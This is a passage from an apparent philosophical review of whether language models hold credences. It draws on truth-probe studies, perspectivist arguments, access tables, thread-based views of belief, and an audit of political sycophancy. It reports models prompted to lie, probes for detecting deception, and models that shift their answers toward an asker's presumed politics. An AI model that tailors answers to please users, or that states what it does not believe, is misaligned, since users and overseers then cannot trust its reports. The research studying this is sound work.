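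Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on elementary facts, plus questions where the system prompt told the model to give the wrong answer. The probe scored 0.980 when each answer followed its own prompt and 0.976 when both followed the persona's, and it scored at least 0.900 in all three models. This shows that, for single questions about elementary facts, the activations contain a signal that tracks truth even when the persona changes. They didn't test long conversations, where the reversals occurred.

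But the study still relies on the reference context, because it defines a model's "default belief" as what the helpful assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. The experimenters sampled five replies to each question under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and dropped every question the assistant got wrong. So in the test the assistant's belief always matches the truth, and Jayabahu's argument applies again. Only questions on which the assistant is sincerely mistaken could show whether the probe tracks the assistant's beliefs or the facts.

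A steady probe reading also isn't quite the same as a steady belief. Von Klinski and colleagues labelled answers by the facts even when the prompt called for the opposite, so training rewarded the probe for ignoring the prompt. Sturgeon and colleagues used different labels, training a probe to tell claims believed in a given era from matched falsehoods. It was right 95.2% of the time, and its direction was almost unrelated to the truth probe's (a cosine similarity of −0.003, where 1 means the same direction). The activations therefore carry information about both what is true and what Darwin would accept, and the researcher's labels determine which one the probe reads.

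Some researchers try to find directions that don't depend on examples of true and false statements. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) hypothesises that behaviour carries over between settings through personas, so probes aimed at personas should carry over too. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) built such a direction by subtracting the average activations of honest characters from those of deceptive ones. In three of four models, it ranked lies better across a set of benchmarks than probes trained on a single dataset did. But when tested for false claims of ignorance, it mainly tracked the wording, and flagged "I do not know" whether or not the model knew.

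They therefore tried a direction based on knowledge. They put the same denial after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could answer, such as those about unrecorded private details. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. This comes closer to reading what a model knows rather than how it talks. But Al Zami and colleagues treat a model's belief as what it consistently asserts when under no pressure to lie, which is still an answer in a favoured context.

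### Whether the state does any work

Mentalists require a credence to help cause behaviour, and being able to read something from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. The evidence that models use the directions found by probes is mixed. Schouten and colleagues pushed a premise's activations towards "false" and found that the score of a statement it supported fell by up to about 10 percentage points, which suggests that the direction plays some part in inference. Adarsh and colleagues could reliably flip a model's outputs by pushing its activations along the direction they had found. But when Jayabahu pushed his deceptive Gemma along the direction from which the true bit could be read perfectly, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that directions that detect truth across many domains are worse at steering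 a model than directions specific to one domain. One explanation it offers is that the general direction is a blend of the specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. If so, the reading from a probe that works across contexts might summarise several internal states well without itself corresponding to one.

A defender can reply that every instrument has to be calibrated somewhere, and that the original context no longer matters once a probe gives steady readings in contexts it wasn't trained on. This is a good reply for elementary facts, because researchers can check the readings against the answers. It is weaker for questions with no agreed answer. For example, to say that Gemma's representation of "Do you experience qualia?" had reversed, Lampinen and colleagues first had to count one reply as factual. They chose the denial, which is also what Gemma usually says when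 the context is empty.

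## The argument that every context is one perspective

Plain questions, the default assistant, chains of prompts and truth probes all depend on a choice of context. A perspectivist thinks this is unavoidable because every context puts a model into one perspective among many, none of which is the model's own.

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, defend a version of this view. They think it is a mistake to treat a language model as an individual with its own values, personality and knowledge. Their argument has three premises:

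1. A model learns from texts that people wrote from many perspectives, each with its own values, knowledge and cultural background. Post-training doesn't remove this variety, because the feedback it uses also comes from many people.
2. Any input selects among these perspectives, and the selected perspective affects the output.
3. Nobody can use a model without giving it an input, and so without inducing a perspective.

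It follows that every answer comes from some perspective. Kovač and colleagues compare this to quantum mechanics, where a particle can be in a superposition of states until a measurement leaves it in one of them. In their comparison, the prompt corresponds to the measurement.

To show that no context is privileged, the argument needs a fourth premise, which is that an answer could express the model's own credence only if it came from no perspective at all. Kovač and colleagues don't state this premise, and they conclude only that answers in one context are weak evidence about answers in others. The best reason to accept the premise is that the same weights produce every answer in the same way. If a model affirms a claim with probability 0.9 in one perspective and 0.4 in another, nothing in the computation marks 0.9 as the model's own credence.

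### Perspectives and characters

A perspective in this sense need not belong to anyone. Kovač and colleagues point out that an automatic process writes a log file and thousands of people may have written a piece of code, so neither text has a single speaker. A model can continue both. If a configuration file has a line for the capital of France, the model will give "Paris" some probability as the next word, although the file contains no character who could believe that Paris is the capital.

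*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes models in terms of characters. In the systems it discusses, a hidden prompt introduces a dialogue and describes one of the speakers, and the model continues as such a speaker probably would, based on its training text. The paper compares the model to an improv performer because the model isn't committed in advance to one well-defined part. At any moment, many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out.

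Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user tells the model to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates the last reply, the model sometimes names a different object that also fits its earlier answers, so it never chose an object at the start. They think that a model likewise doesn't choose a single character at the start.

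On this account, the characters can appear to have beliefs, but the system that simulates them has none, and the base model has no "true authentic voice". The assistant replies "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France because a helpful and knowledgeable assistant would, and because this fact often appears in the training text in places where accuracy matters. A model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup final may reply that France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues would say it is playing a truthful person in 2018, not that it believes this. If they are right, looking for a neutral context is pointless, since there is no credence for it to reveal.

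However, the account is about base models. Shanahan and colleagues say that the effect of post-training on it is unclear, and that the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down. Their test also gives a different result for plain facts, since a regenerated reply about the capital of France will almost always be "Paris" again. They suggest that regenerated replies vary little when a character speaks in good faith and more when it makes things up, and they attribute good-faith errors to incorrect information in the weights. The account therefore allows for something stable beneath the characters, even if it isn't a belief.

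### How far irrelevant text moves a model's values

Kovač and colleagues supported their argument with experiments on gpt-3.5-turbo, which powered ChatGPT in early 2023. They gave the model questionnaires that psychologists had developed for people, one question at a time. The questionnaires covered ten personal values, such as achievement and tradition, and six cultural ones, such as indulgence. They repeated everything with the answer options in 50 random orders to control for the effect of order.

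They varied the context in three ways that have no obvious connection to values. In one experiment, the question came at the end of a short conversation about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke. In another, it appeared as a chat message, a configuration file, or code in Python, C++ or LaTeX. In the third, it followed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a kind of music, such as reggae or gospel.

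Conversations and formats each shifted all sixteen values. The music paragraphs shifted all but three (power, power distance and masculinity), so 45 of the 48 tests showed a significant effect. The model scored higher on indulgence after the joke than after the grammar exercise, and lower on benevolence in C++ than in chat. Kovač and colleagues report that the changes were often much larger than those psychologists find in people over several years.

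Models vary widely in this respect. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) had 21 models hold conversations on five topics, then compared how each model ranked its values after each conversation. With no persona, the average correlation between rankings was 0.84 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct but only 0.17 for the base version of Llama 2 70B. Every post-trained model was more stable than its base version. Post-training can therefore reduce the effect of irrelevant text even if the first premise is true and the feedback comes from many people.

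More recent models give repeatable scores when the context doesn't change. *PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave a personality test to several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and found very little variation between runs under neutral conditions. The scores moved when the prompt described a place, such as a bar, or a life event, such as losing a job. Some of Gemini's scores rose by up to 10 points on a scale with a maximum of 60. These prompts told the model to take the situation into account, so the shifts partly reflect instruction-following. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also reports that descriptions of situations move a model's expressed values in particular directions rather than just adding noise.

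A model's giving the same answer each time in the same context is weak evidence against the perspectivist, who would expect that context to induce the same perspective each time. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes a similar point about some personality measurement. It calls this measurement "prompt archaeology" because researchers who ask repeatedly may uncover features of the prompt that trigger a consistent pattern in the output, and mistake the pattern for a lasting disposition.

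None of these studies measured credences in facts. An experiment on pronouns comes a little closer, because it concerns a guess about a person. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, had models choose pronouns in sentences where, for example, a mechanic tells a customer that "he" or "she" has finished a repair. When an earlier sentence used a pronoun for the customer, that pronoun became the best predictor of the one chosen for the mechanic, although it is no evidence about the mechanic. The correlation with gender stereotypes weakened or disappeared.

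Kumar and colleagues then tested whether each model had a fixed probability of choosing "she" that the earlier pronoun pushed up or down. Their analysis ruled this out for 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model. This is the best evidence here for the perspectivist's view that there is no prior opinion for a context to distort. But the mechanic's gender was unknown and the models had to pick one, so the result may not extend to claims that a model has information about.

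### Language as a choice with no blank option

An experimenter can leave out the system prompt and the paragraph about reggae, but has to ask the question in some language. Language is also a stricter test than values, because the truth of a factual claim doesn't depend on the language of the question.

In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. They scored each claim by how much the model favoured "TRUE" over "FALSE" and measured how well the scores separated true claims from false ones. All eight models did better in English than in the other languages. For the smallest, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Of the claims they judged correctly in English, the models misjudged an average of 15.7% in another language.

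The gap depends on the model. *SWORD* (2026) tested whether models reject distorted versions of facts from the database Wikidata. The verdicts of Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo fell into two groups, one for Western languages and one for Asian languages, while those of Gemini 2.5 Flash showed little such grouping.

Even strong models are affected by the language of a question when the fact is obscure. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models, partly on questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. One question was when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was established. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the correct year, 1992, when asked in Hindi, the language of the article, but often gave a wrong year when asked in Hebrew.

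The model's answers in Hebrew were spread around roughly the right year. If it had no access to the fact in Hebrew, they should have been scattered over the centuries. Piratla and colleagues found the same pattern more generally. As they combined more answers to each question, the results in different languages drew closer together. They estimate that in 90% to 95% of cases, changing the language makes the answers more variable without moving their centre.

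They model this as a change of scale, in which the scores of the possible answers keep their proportions but move closer together, much as they would at a higher temperature. In an invented case with two possible answers, suppose that the right one leads by 3 points in Hindi and by 1 point in Hebrew. Its probability is then

exp(3) / (exp(3) + 1) = 0.95 in Hindi, and

exp(1) / (exp(1) + 1) = 0.73 in Hebrew.

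Both languages favour the same answer, so either shows which one the model would pick, but anyone who wants the model's credence still has to choose between 0.95 and 0.73. The difference is smaller for claims the model is nearly certain about. With the same change of scale, a probability of 0.999 in Hindi becomes 0.91 in Hebrew.

### Listing what is available in each context

Philosophers have a way to describe an agent whose answers depend on how someone asks the question. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) imagine Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone mentions her name, Jack immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't answer. Saying that Jack believes she lives there wrongly implies that he can answer that question, and saying that he doesn't wrongly implies that he can't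 place her when he hears her name.

Elga and Rayo propose to list what is available to an agent relative to elicitation conditions, which are the situations in which the agent has to answer or act. They call the list an access table. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, put a whole set of credences in each row. An invented table for a language model might look like this, where the only text that mentions the library is in Hindi:

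| Context | "Paris is the capital of France" | "The town library opened in 1987" |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Question in Hindi | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Comment in a Python file | 0.97 | 0.40 |

Under the rule for action, an agent should rely on the row for its present situation. Suppose a ticket costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if the library opened in 1987. The model should buy the ticket when the offer comes in Hindi and refuse it when the offer comes in English. This fits the perspectivist's view, since we can use the table to predict behaviour without treating any row as the true one.

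Listing the model's credence in each context also keeps information that a summary would lose. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but confidently helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. She is confused rather than uncertain, since she never hesitates, but calling her confused wouldn't distinguish her from a witness who made the opposite choices. Similarly, reporting that the model's credence in the library claim lies between 0.40 and 0.90 would omit which context produces which figure.

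The method needs a limit on the number of rows. Elga and Rayo want enough rows to predict as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but few enough that the table remains a systematic description. If paragraphs about reggae and gospel need different rows, the table starts to become a list of outputs. Elga and Rayo leave open whether an agent has one correct table or whether theorists should use whichever table is most fruitful.

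Elga and Rayo allow that Jack can have beliefs of his own. They think a belief depends on the whole table, and that it is right to ascribe one when the table predicts enough of the behaviour people would expect of someone who held it. They say the same of confidence, so a low figure in one row doesn't make the agent doubtful. By this standard, the model in the example is confident that Paris is the capital of France, but its opinion of the library can't be described briefly. A model could then have beliefs of its own even though no context is privileged, a possibility both sides tend to overlook.

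### Whether some contexts are better than others

The first three premises don't show that all contexts are equally good. Everyone in a theatre sees the stage from some seat, but a seat behind a pillar is worse than one in the middle. Someone who appeals to normal conditions can agree that the default assistant is one perspective and still give a reason for preferring it. The fourth premise rules this out by requiring a privileged context to have no perspective, but a non-arbitrary reason for preferring a context is enough to privilege it.

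Jack's case suggests one such reason. Mentioning Beatrice's name is a better way to find out what he knows than asking about 23-H, because it brings out information that the question doesn't. The witness's case is different, because she gives both answers confidently and nothing in her behaviour favours either.

Language seems to resemble Jack's case more than the witness's. Ahmad and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of the small Llama model, and it separated true from false claims in Arabic with an AUROC of 0.871, although the model's own verdicts were close to guessing. Across all eight models, they attribute slightly more than half of the gap between English and other languages to information the model fails to encode, and the rest to information it encodes but doesn't use in its verdict. They then shifted and rotated each language's activations to line up with those for English,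 without changing any weights. This closed 75% of the gap on average and raised the small model's Arabic score to 0.841. The original Arabic verdicts are therefore hard to describe as an equally good expression of another perspective.

English was better on average for a mixed set of claims, but that doesn't make it the neutral language, because one context can be better than another for a particular claim without being the best for every claim. Hindi was better for Kreeda Bharti, and in the invented table the best row for Paris isn't the best row for the library.

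The perspectivist also has to explain why contexts agree so well on plain facts. Shanahan and colleagues' account of "Paris" offers an explanation. Writers of nearly every kind agree about the capital of France, so nearly every character does too. The agreement would then come from the training text and would not require the model to have an opinion of its own. If this is right, contexts should agree wherever writers do, including on popular errors.

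The explanation works less well for facts that only one group of writers recorded. Piratla and colleagues chose questions whose source article existed in a single language, so agreement between Hebrew and Hindi encyclopedias can't explain why the answers in those languages centre on the same year. Other pages may mention the fact, but probably not often. Information that the model learned from one perspective seems to be available in others, though less reliably. The simplest explanation is that many contexts draw on a common store of information.

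A perspectivist can accept the common store but deny that it is a credence, since a store can hold information without believing it, as a dictionary does. The store might determine which answer comes first, while each context determines how strongly the model favours it, as the figures of 0.95 and 0.73 suggest. This is a good reply because the dispute is about degree of belief, not only the best guess. It also explains why agreement on plain facts is weaker evidence against perspectivism than it looks. Every context gives a figure close to 1 for Paris, so the choice of context matters mainly for uncertain claims, where the figures differ.

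Another reply is that "better" has so far meant "more accurate." A model might answer medical questions most accurately when playing an eminent physician, but few people would infer that the physician's credences were the model's own. A bare question raises a similar problem if the model assumes an asker whom the prompt doesn't mention. The perspectivist can therefore accept that some contexts produce more accurate answers but deny that accuracy shows whose credence an answer expresses.

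However, denying that any figure in an access table is the model's credence creates a difficulty. The figures predict answers and bets, and many people would therefore be willing to call them credences. If they are, they must belong to something other than the model, such as the conversation or the character who speaks in it.

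## Assigning credences to conversations or characters

If the figures in an access table are credences but not the model's, something else must hold them. Several philosophers attribute credences to each conversation, or to the character who speaks in it, rather than to the model. On this view, a model that gives a claim 0.9 in one conversation and 0.4 in another is no more puzzling than two people who disagree.

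In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers defends a cautious version of this view. He argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs", and that each exists in a conversation thread, not in the abstract model or the hardware.

### Quasi-belief

A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes p. Philosophers known as interpretivists hold that this is all there is to believing p. Chalmers uses their definition only to define quasi-belief, so he doesn't have to decide whether language models have real beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his admission that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. Even a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map has them, because it behaves as if it believed that the apartment occupies a certain space.

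The definition also covers degrees of belief. A system has a quasi-credence of 0.9 in p if the best interpretation of its behaviour is that it is 90% sure of p. It might say "90%" when asked how likely p is, and pay up to 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if p is true. This avoids the dispute between mentalists and behaviourists, but an interpreter still has to decide which behaviour to interpret together. Replies from the same conversation usually fit one set of beliefs better than replies from thousands of conversations do.

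### From the model to the thread

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list five conditions that Chalmers wants the entity we talk to to meet. It should really process the inputs and produce the outputs, last through the conversation, appear to have coherent beliefs and desires, actually have those beliefs and desires, and form a single system. Chalmers considers four candidates.

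- The model is the abstract function that the architecture and weights define. Chalmers objects that it needn't be running anywhere, that it doesn't change during a conversation, and that it behaves too differently across contexts for any coherent description to fit.
- A hardware instance is a particular machine running the model. But one machine may handle many conversations at once, and successive messages in one conversation may go to New York, Texas and California.
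- A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever machines. Chalmers rejects this too, because a provider can switch models halfway through and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.
- A thread is a series of instances, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. This is the candidate Chalmers prefers.

The last objection to assigning credences to the model rests on the perspectivist's evidence. Kovač and colleagues concluded from that evidence that a model isn't an individual, whereas Chalmers concludes that the individuals are smaller than the model.

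Beckmann and Butlin would stop at the virtual instance. A model stores intermediate results for each token it processes and uses them to predict later ones. In Llama 3 70B, a prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 connections to these results (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens), each carrying 128 numbers. The stored results can include something like a plan. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude started the line. A different model that took over midway would receive the words written so far but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit".

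The two views describe credence differently when a provider switches models. If the old model had a credence of 0.9 in a claim and the new one has 0.4, Beckmann and Butlin would count two believers, while Chalmers would count one thread whose credence fell without any new evidence.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks nothing persists through a conversation except the transcript. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* quotes his analogy with a clinic where patients see a different doctor each time, and passing on detailed notes doesn't turn the doctors into one person. The post replies that text is all a model receives, so a fair analogy would give each new doctor the same brain and the same history of experience as the last.

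Beckmann and Butlin also have some preliminary evidence, against Birch, that a conversation carries forward more than its text. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as conscious, and altered the stored results for its earlier replies without changing the transcript. When they asked the model who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten without the alteration, and a "language model" every time with it.

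Even if Birch is right, a single reply can express a credence, since he allows that a model might have momentary mental states. But comparing a probability stated early in a conversation with a bet made later requires a believer that persists from one to the other.

### Characters as real patterns

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that the character is what has the beliefs. They rely on Daniel Dennett's view that a pattern is real if it allows a more efficient description than a full list of the physical details. For example, the Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A "glider" is a shape that moves across the grid, and it is easier to follow than every cell. Likewise, a conversation is much easier to predict by attributing beliefs to a character than by describing the computation.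 On Dennett's view, that is enough for the character to have beliefs. Keeling and Street argue only that characters plausibly have minds if Dennett is right, and they don't try to prove that he is.

Their Dungeons & Dragons example shows that a character doesn't have a mind just because attributing one to it is useful. Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen, and Callum can predict the Queen's next move from her desire for order at court. But he can predict it equally well from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her beliefs about the Queen, which also explain what Roberta does when she steps out of the role. The two players' minds explain everything that would be explained by giving their characters minds as well, so there is no need to attribute one to the Queen.

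A chatbot's character would lack a mind for the same reason only if something else played Roberta's part. Keeling and Street consider two candidates.

A chatbot's replies can correct a user's predictions about its character, which suggests that the user isn't just imagining the character. Two users who make the same wrong prediction get the same correction. In the film *Cast Away*, the castaway Chuck imagines a character for his volleyball, Wilson. A second castaway would have no reason to agree with Chuck about Wilson's opinions, because the ball never does anything that could correct either of them.

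Keeling and Street reject the other candidate, the model, because many copies of it, or even different models, may contribute to one character's replies, and because a post-trained model shows no coherent psychology outside its dialogues. They therefore place the character's mind in the conversation. On this view, a character that the weights could produce but no conversation has yet produced is only a potential mind.

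Keeling and Street's point about copies is weak. They argue that a character's mind survives a switch between identical copies because the copies would continue the conversation in the same way, but it is hard to see why the same switch should rule out a mind in the model. Their other point is better, but it mostly concerns motives and personality. Factual information seems to be much the same whichever character is speaking, so on questions of fact the model may resemble Roberta more than they allow.

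In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider conversations because of a different problem, the instability of models' answers, which they think may be the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. One reply they suggest is that each session creates a new agent, so the one playing chess today has no interest in the poetry that another wrote yesterday. Commenting on a post by pauldfr, Simon Goldstein says that he and Harvey Lederman defend this view, and he calls the search for a single set of beliefs for a whole model misguided. Unlike Chalmers, Goldstein and Lederman consider these beliefs real. Goldstein says that beliefs exist if the best theory of behaviour includes them, just as tectonic plates exist if the best theory of geology includes them.

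### One claim in two threads

Suppose the same model runs two threads, a conversation in Hindi and a coding session. As in the invented access table, the first gives 0.90 to the claim that the town library opened in 1987, and the second gives it 0.40.

The credences of 0.40 in the coding session and 0.90 in the Hindi thread could both be right if the Hindi thread contained evidence for the claim. A credence of 0.40 corresponds to odds of 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.667. A newspaper cutting that was 13.5 times as likely to turn up if the claim were true as if it were false would raise the odds to 9, a credence of 0.90. Who holds the credence matters only if neither thread contains such evidence.

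A bookmaker now charges the Hindi thread 85 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the library opened in 1987, and buys an identical ticket from the coding thread for 45 cents. Each thread expects to gain 5 cents by its own credence. The payouts cancel, so the bookmaker makes 40 cents whether or not the library opened in 1987. If a single believer accepted both bets, it agreed to a certain loss, which is the standard sign of incoherent credences, but if the threads are two believers, neither was irrational.

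| Owner of the credence | What 0.90 and 0.40 are |
|---|---|
| The model | Conflicting credences of one believer |
| The thread, or the character in it | Credences of two believers who disagree |
| A persona, in every conversation where it appears | One believer's conflict if both threads have the same persona, otherwise a disagreement |
| The default assistant | One credence and one performance, if the other thread is role-play |

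Beckmann and Butlin propose the third option and a narrower one, on which a mind lasts only while one persona stays active in one conversation. They use "persona" only for a stable profile that the model tends to settle into, such as the helpful assistant. A role like Darwin is shallower, because it leaves the model's truth representations largely intact. If the 0.40 came from a thread in which the model was playing Darwin, they could treat it as a performance by an assistant whose credence was still 0.90. A coding session needs no such role, so there is little reason to read the 0.40 in this example as a performance.

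### Whether every thread needs a neutral opening

A thread begins with a template, a language and perhaps a system prompt, which all affect its credences. Defenders of the thread view can reasonably say that we don't need to know which opening is neutral, because the opening helps to create the believer, so there was no earlier credence for it to distort.

The reply works best for a conversation that is already under way. A researcher can copy it at a chosen point and ask each copy a different question, since all the copies have the same past. If the question is the first message, however, there is no earlier conversation whose credence it could measure. Two equivalent wordings would start two conversations, and if they produced different figures, the view would imply that there were two believers, where most people would see one believer measured twice. Copies of a long conversation could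 also produce different figures for equivalent wordings, so the problem of wording remains there too.

Congdon points out that an instruction to play a villain can reverse a thread's quasi-beliefs at once, and he doubts that anything so easily reversed is a psychological state. Keeling and Street suggest that such a sudden change may replace one character with another, whereas gradual drift is more like growing up. Treating the change as a replacement keeps each believer coherent but increases the number of believers. Congdon would divide threads even further, down to the production of each token, which would leave no lasting believer whose answers could conflict with its bets.

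### What the shared weights explain

If every conversation thread is a believer, a million conversations contain a million separate credences that Paris is the capital of France. That may not matter for quasi-beliefs, since a system needs little to have them. It matters more for Keeling and Street, because they justify attributing minds to characters on the grounds that doing so makes prediction efficient, and they count positing unnecessary minds as a drawback.

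Suppose a million threads each have credences in 1,000 claims, and 99% of those credences match a common list. Recording every thread separately takes a billion figures. Recording the common list and the exceptions takes 1,000 figures plus 10 million, or about a hundredth as many. By Dennett's standard, the common list is a real pattern too, and it describes the model.

A defender of threads could answer that French schoolchildren also agree about Paris without sharing a mind. But children who learned from the same textbook each keep their own memory of it, which doesn't change when the book is revised. Threads continue to depend on the same weights, so retraining the model can change what all its future threads say about a fact, as training on archaic bird names did for the number of US states.

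Goldstein and Levinstein mention the distinction philosophers draw between dispositional beliefs, which people have even when they aren't thinking about them, and occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment. In a language model, the weights would store the dispositional representations, and the activations in a conversation would be the occurrent ones. We could then attribute the standing information about Paris to the model, and the credence active in each thread to that thread.

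This division works well where threads agree, because "the model is nearly certain about Paris" is then true of almost all of them. It doesn't give the model a single credence about the library, even if both dispositions count as the model's own, because the weights dispose it to give 0.90 in one thread and 0.40 in the other.

### Honesty within a thread

If credences belong to threads, a thread is honest when its statements match its own credence. The coding thread is honest when it says "40%", even though the Hindi thread says "90%". To show that the coding thread was lying, a researcher would need evidence from that same thread, such as an offer to pay 80 cents for the ticket.

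This affects how researchers can test for deception. *Confidently Deceptive* checks a model's earlier answer in a fresh context, which on this view means asking someone else. A mismatch would show that the two threads disagree, but showing that one of them lied would require a further argument, perhaps from the information they share. In an alternative reply to instability, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. If so, the same mismatch would be evidence of lying.

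Contradictions within one thread are also hard to interpret. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that when a model contradicts itself and takes no actions, it isn't obvious what evidence could show which statement it believes. The paper suggests studying agents, such as models that write software, because their actions can conflict with what they say.

Honesty within each thread would also protect users less than they might expect. A company could write a system prompt that makes every thread confident in a false claim about its product. Each thread would then report its credence accurately, and any deception would be the company's. To be protected from this, users would need a further standard requiring that threads with the same evidence about a claim give it the same credence.

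## Who the model supposes is asking when nobody is named

The simplest way to start every thread under the same conditions is to use an unmarked prompt, which names no asker for the model to tailor its answer to. But the model may still infer an asker from who tends to ask such questions in its training text. Survey researchers have long dealt with a similar problem, the interviewer effect, in which people's answers vary with how they perceive the interviewer.

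### An experiment that changed only the asker

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, looked for such an effect in political opinions. In earlier audits, models had answered political questionnaires that didn't name an asker, and their answers leaned left. Many people took this lean to be the models' own position. Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that it was partly sycophancy, the tendency of models to adapt their answers to a user's views, and that the models were inferring who the auditor was and adapting to that person.

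In April 2026, the experimenters gave six models three questionnaires with no system prompt: the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from the Pew Political Typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They then repeated the two shorter questionnaires, along with the 500 panel questions that divide Democrats and Republicans most, and varied who was asking. In one condition, each question followed the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." In another, the asker was a progressive Democrat. The questions and answer options stayed the same. The experiment produced 30,990 responses.

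Pew's records show how Democrats and Republicans answered the panel questions, so the experimenters could check which party each model's answer was closer to. Suppose, in an invented example, that a question has four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Democrats split 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% between them, and Republicans 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. If the model picks the second option, its distance from each party is the average number of steps from that option to the party's answers, divided by the maximum of 3:

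Democrats: (0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 2) / 3 = 0.27

Republicans: (0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.40 × 2) / 3 = 0.40.

This answer is closer to the Democrats. The table below gives the share of answers closer to the Democrats on the 500 questions, as a range across the six models. The other columns cover only the 30 most partisan questions. The distances for the student, the retiree and the ordinary American come from follow-up tests, as does the whole last column.

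| Asker | Answers closer to Democrats | Average distance from Democrats | How often models said the asker wanted the Democrat-coded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 0.19 | 87% |
| Student | – | 0.25 | – |
| Nobody named | 70–77% | 0.26 | 75% |
| Retiree | – | 0.29 | – |
| Ordinary American | – | 0.29 | – |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 0.72 | 19% |

When the asker was conservative, every model gave mostly Republican-leaning answers. On the Political Compass Test, which the experimenters scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47. Only GPT-4o stayed left of centre on that test. When the experimenters repeated the main comparisons, most answers stayed the same, so random sampling doesn't explain the shifts.

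The models may have taken "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to write like one, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed. But answers also moved right, though less far, when the asker was a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, "studying policy attitudes", which is harder to read as a request for conservative answers. In *Greener Than Humans?*, on environmental attitudes, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) separate the two possibilities more directly by comparing prompts such as "You are a CFO" with prompts such as "I am a CFO". They too report that models shift towards a user's stated position.

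### What the models said about the unnamed asker

Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the person most likely to be asking. Of 353 usable descriptions, 94% were of a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and 91% cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. In another probe, before giving their own answer, the models had to say which option the asker wanted to hear. When no asker was named, they chose the option most associated with Democrats 75% of the time and the one most associated with Republicans 11% of the time.

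Törnberg and Schimmel caution that a model's account of itself can differ from the computation behind its answers, so they treat these replies as evidence of how the models interpret the prompt, not as a direct view of the mechanism. The request itself may also have led the models to invent an asker, since a model told to describe one will do so whether or not it had assumed one before.

The results of the two probes also don't fit together well. The unnamed asker averaged 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the midpoint, yet the models predicted that this asker would want the Democrat-coded answer about seven times as often as the Republican-coded one. Perhaps they predicted that a centrist researcher would want the answers the models would have given anyway. In that case, the models' own leaning shaped their predictions about the asker, rather than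 the other way round.

### Two explanations of the default answers

On Törnberg and Schimmel's account, the models lean left by default partly because they suppose that the asker wants left-leaning answers. This explains why a progressive asker made so little difference, since the models were already answering someone similar. But the models would show the same asymmetry if they had a left-leaning disposition of their own and shifted toward the asker's views only when the asker seemed to disagree, which a progressive asker would not.

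Törnberg and Schimmel also argue against a fixed ideology on the grounds that the models that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. I don't think this adds much to their case. If all six models ended up at about the same conservative position, the ones that started further away had to move further, whatever explains where they started. Six models are also very few for a correlation.

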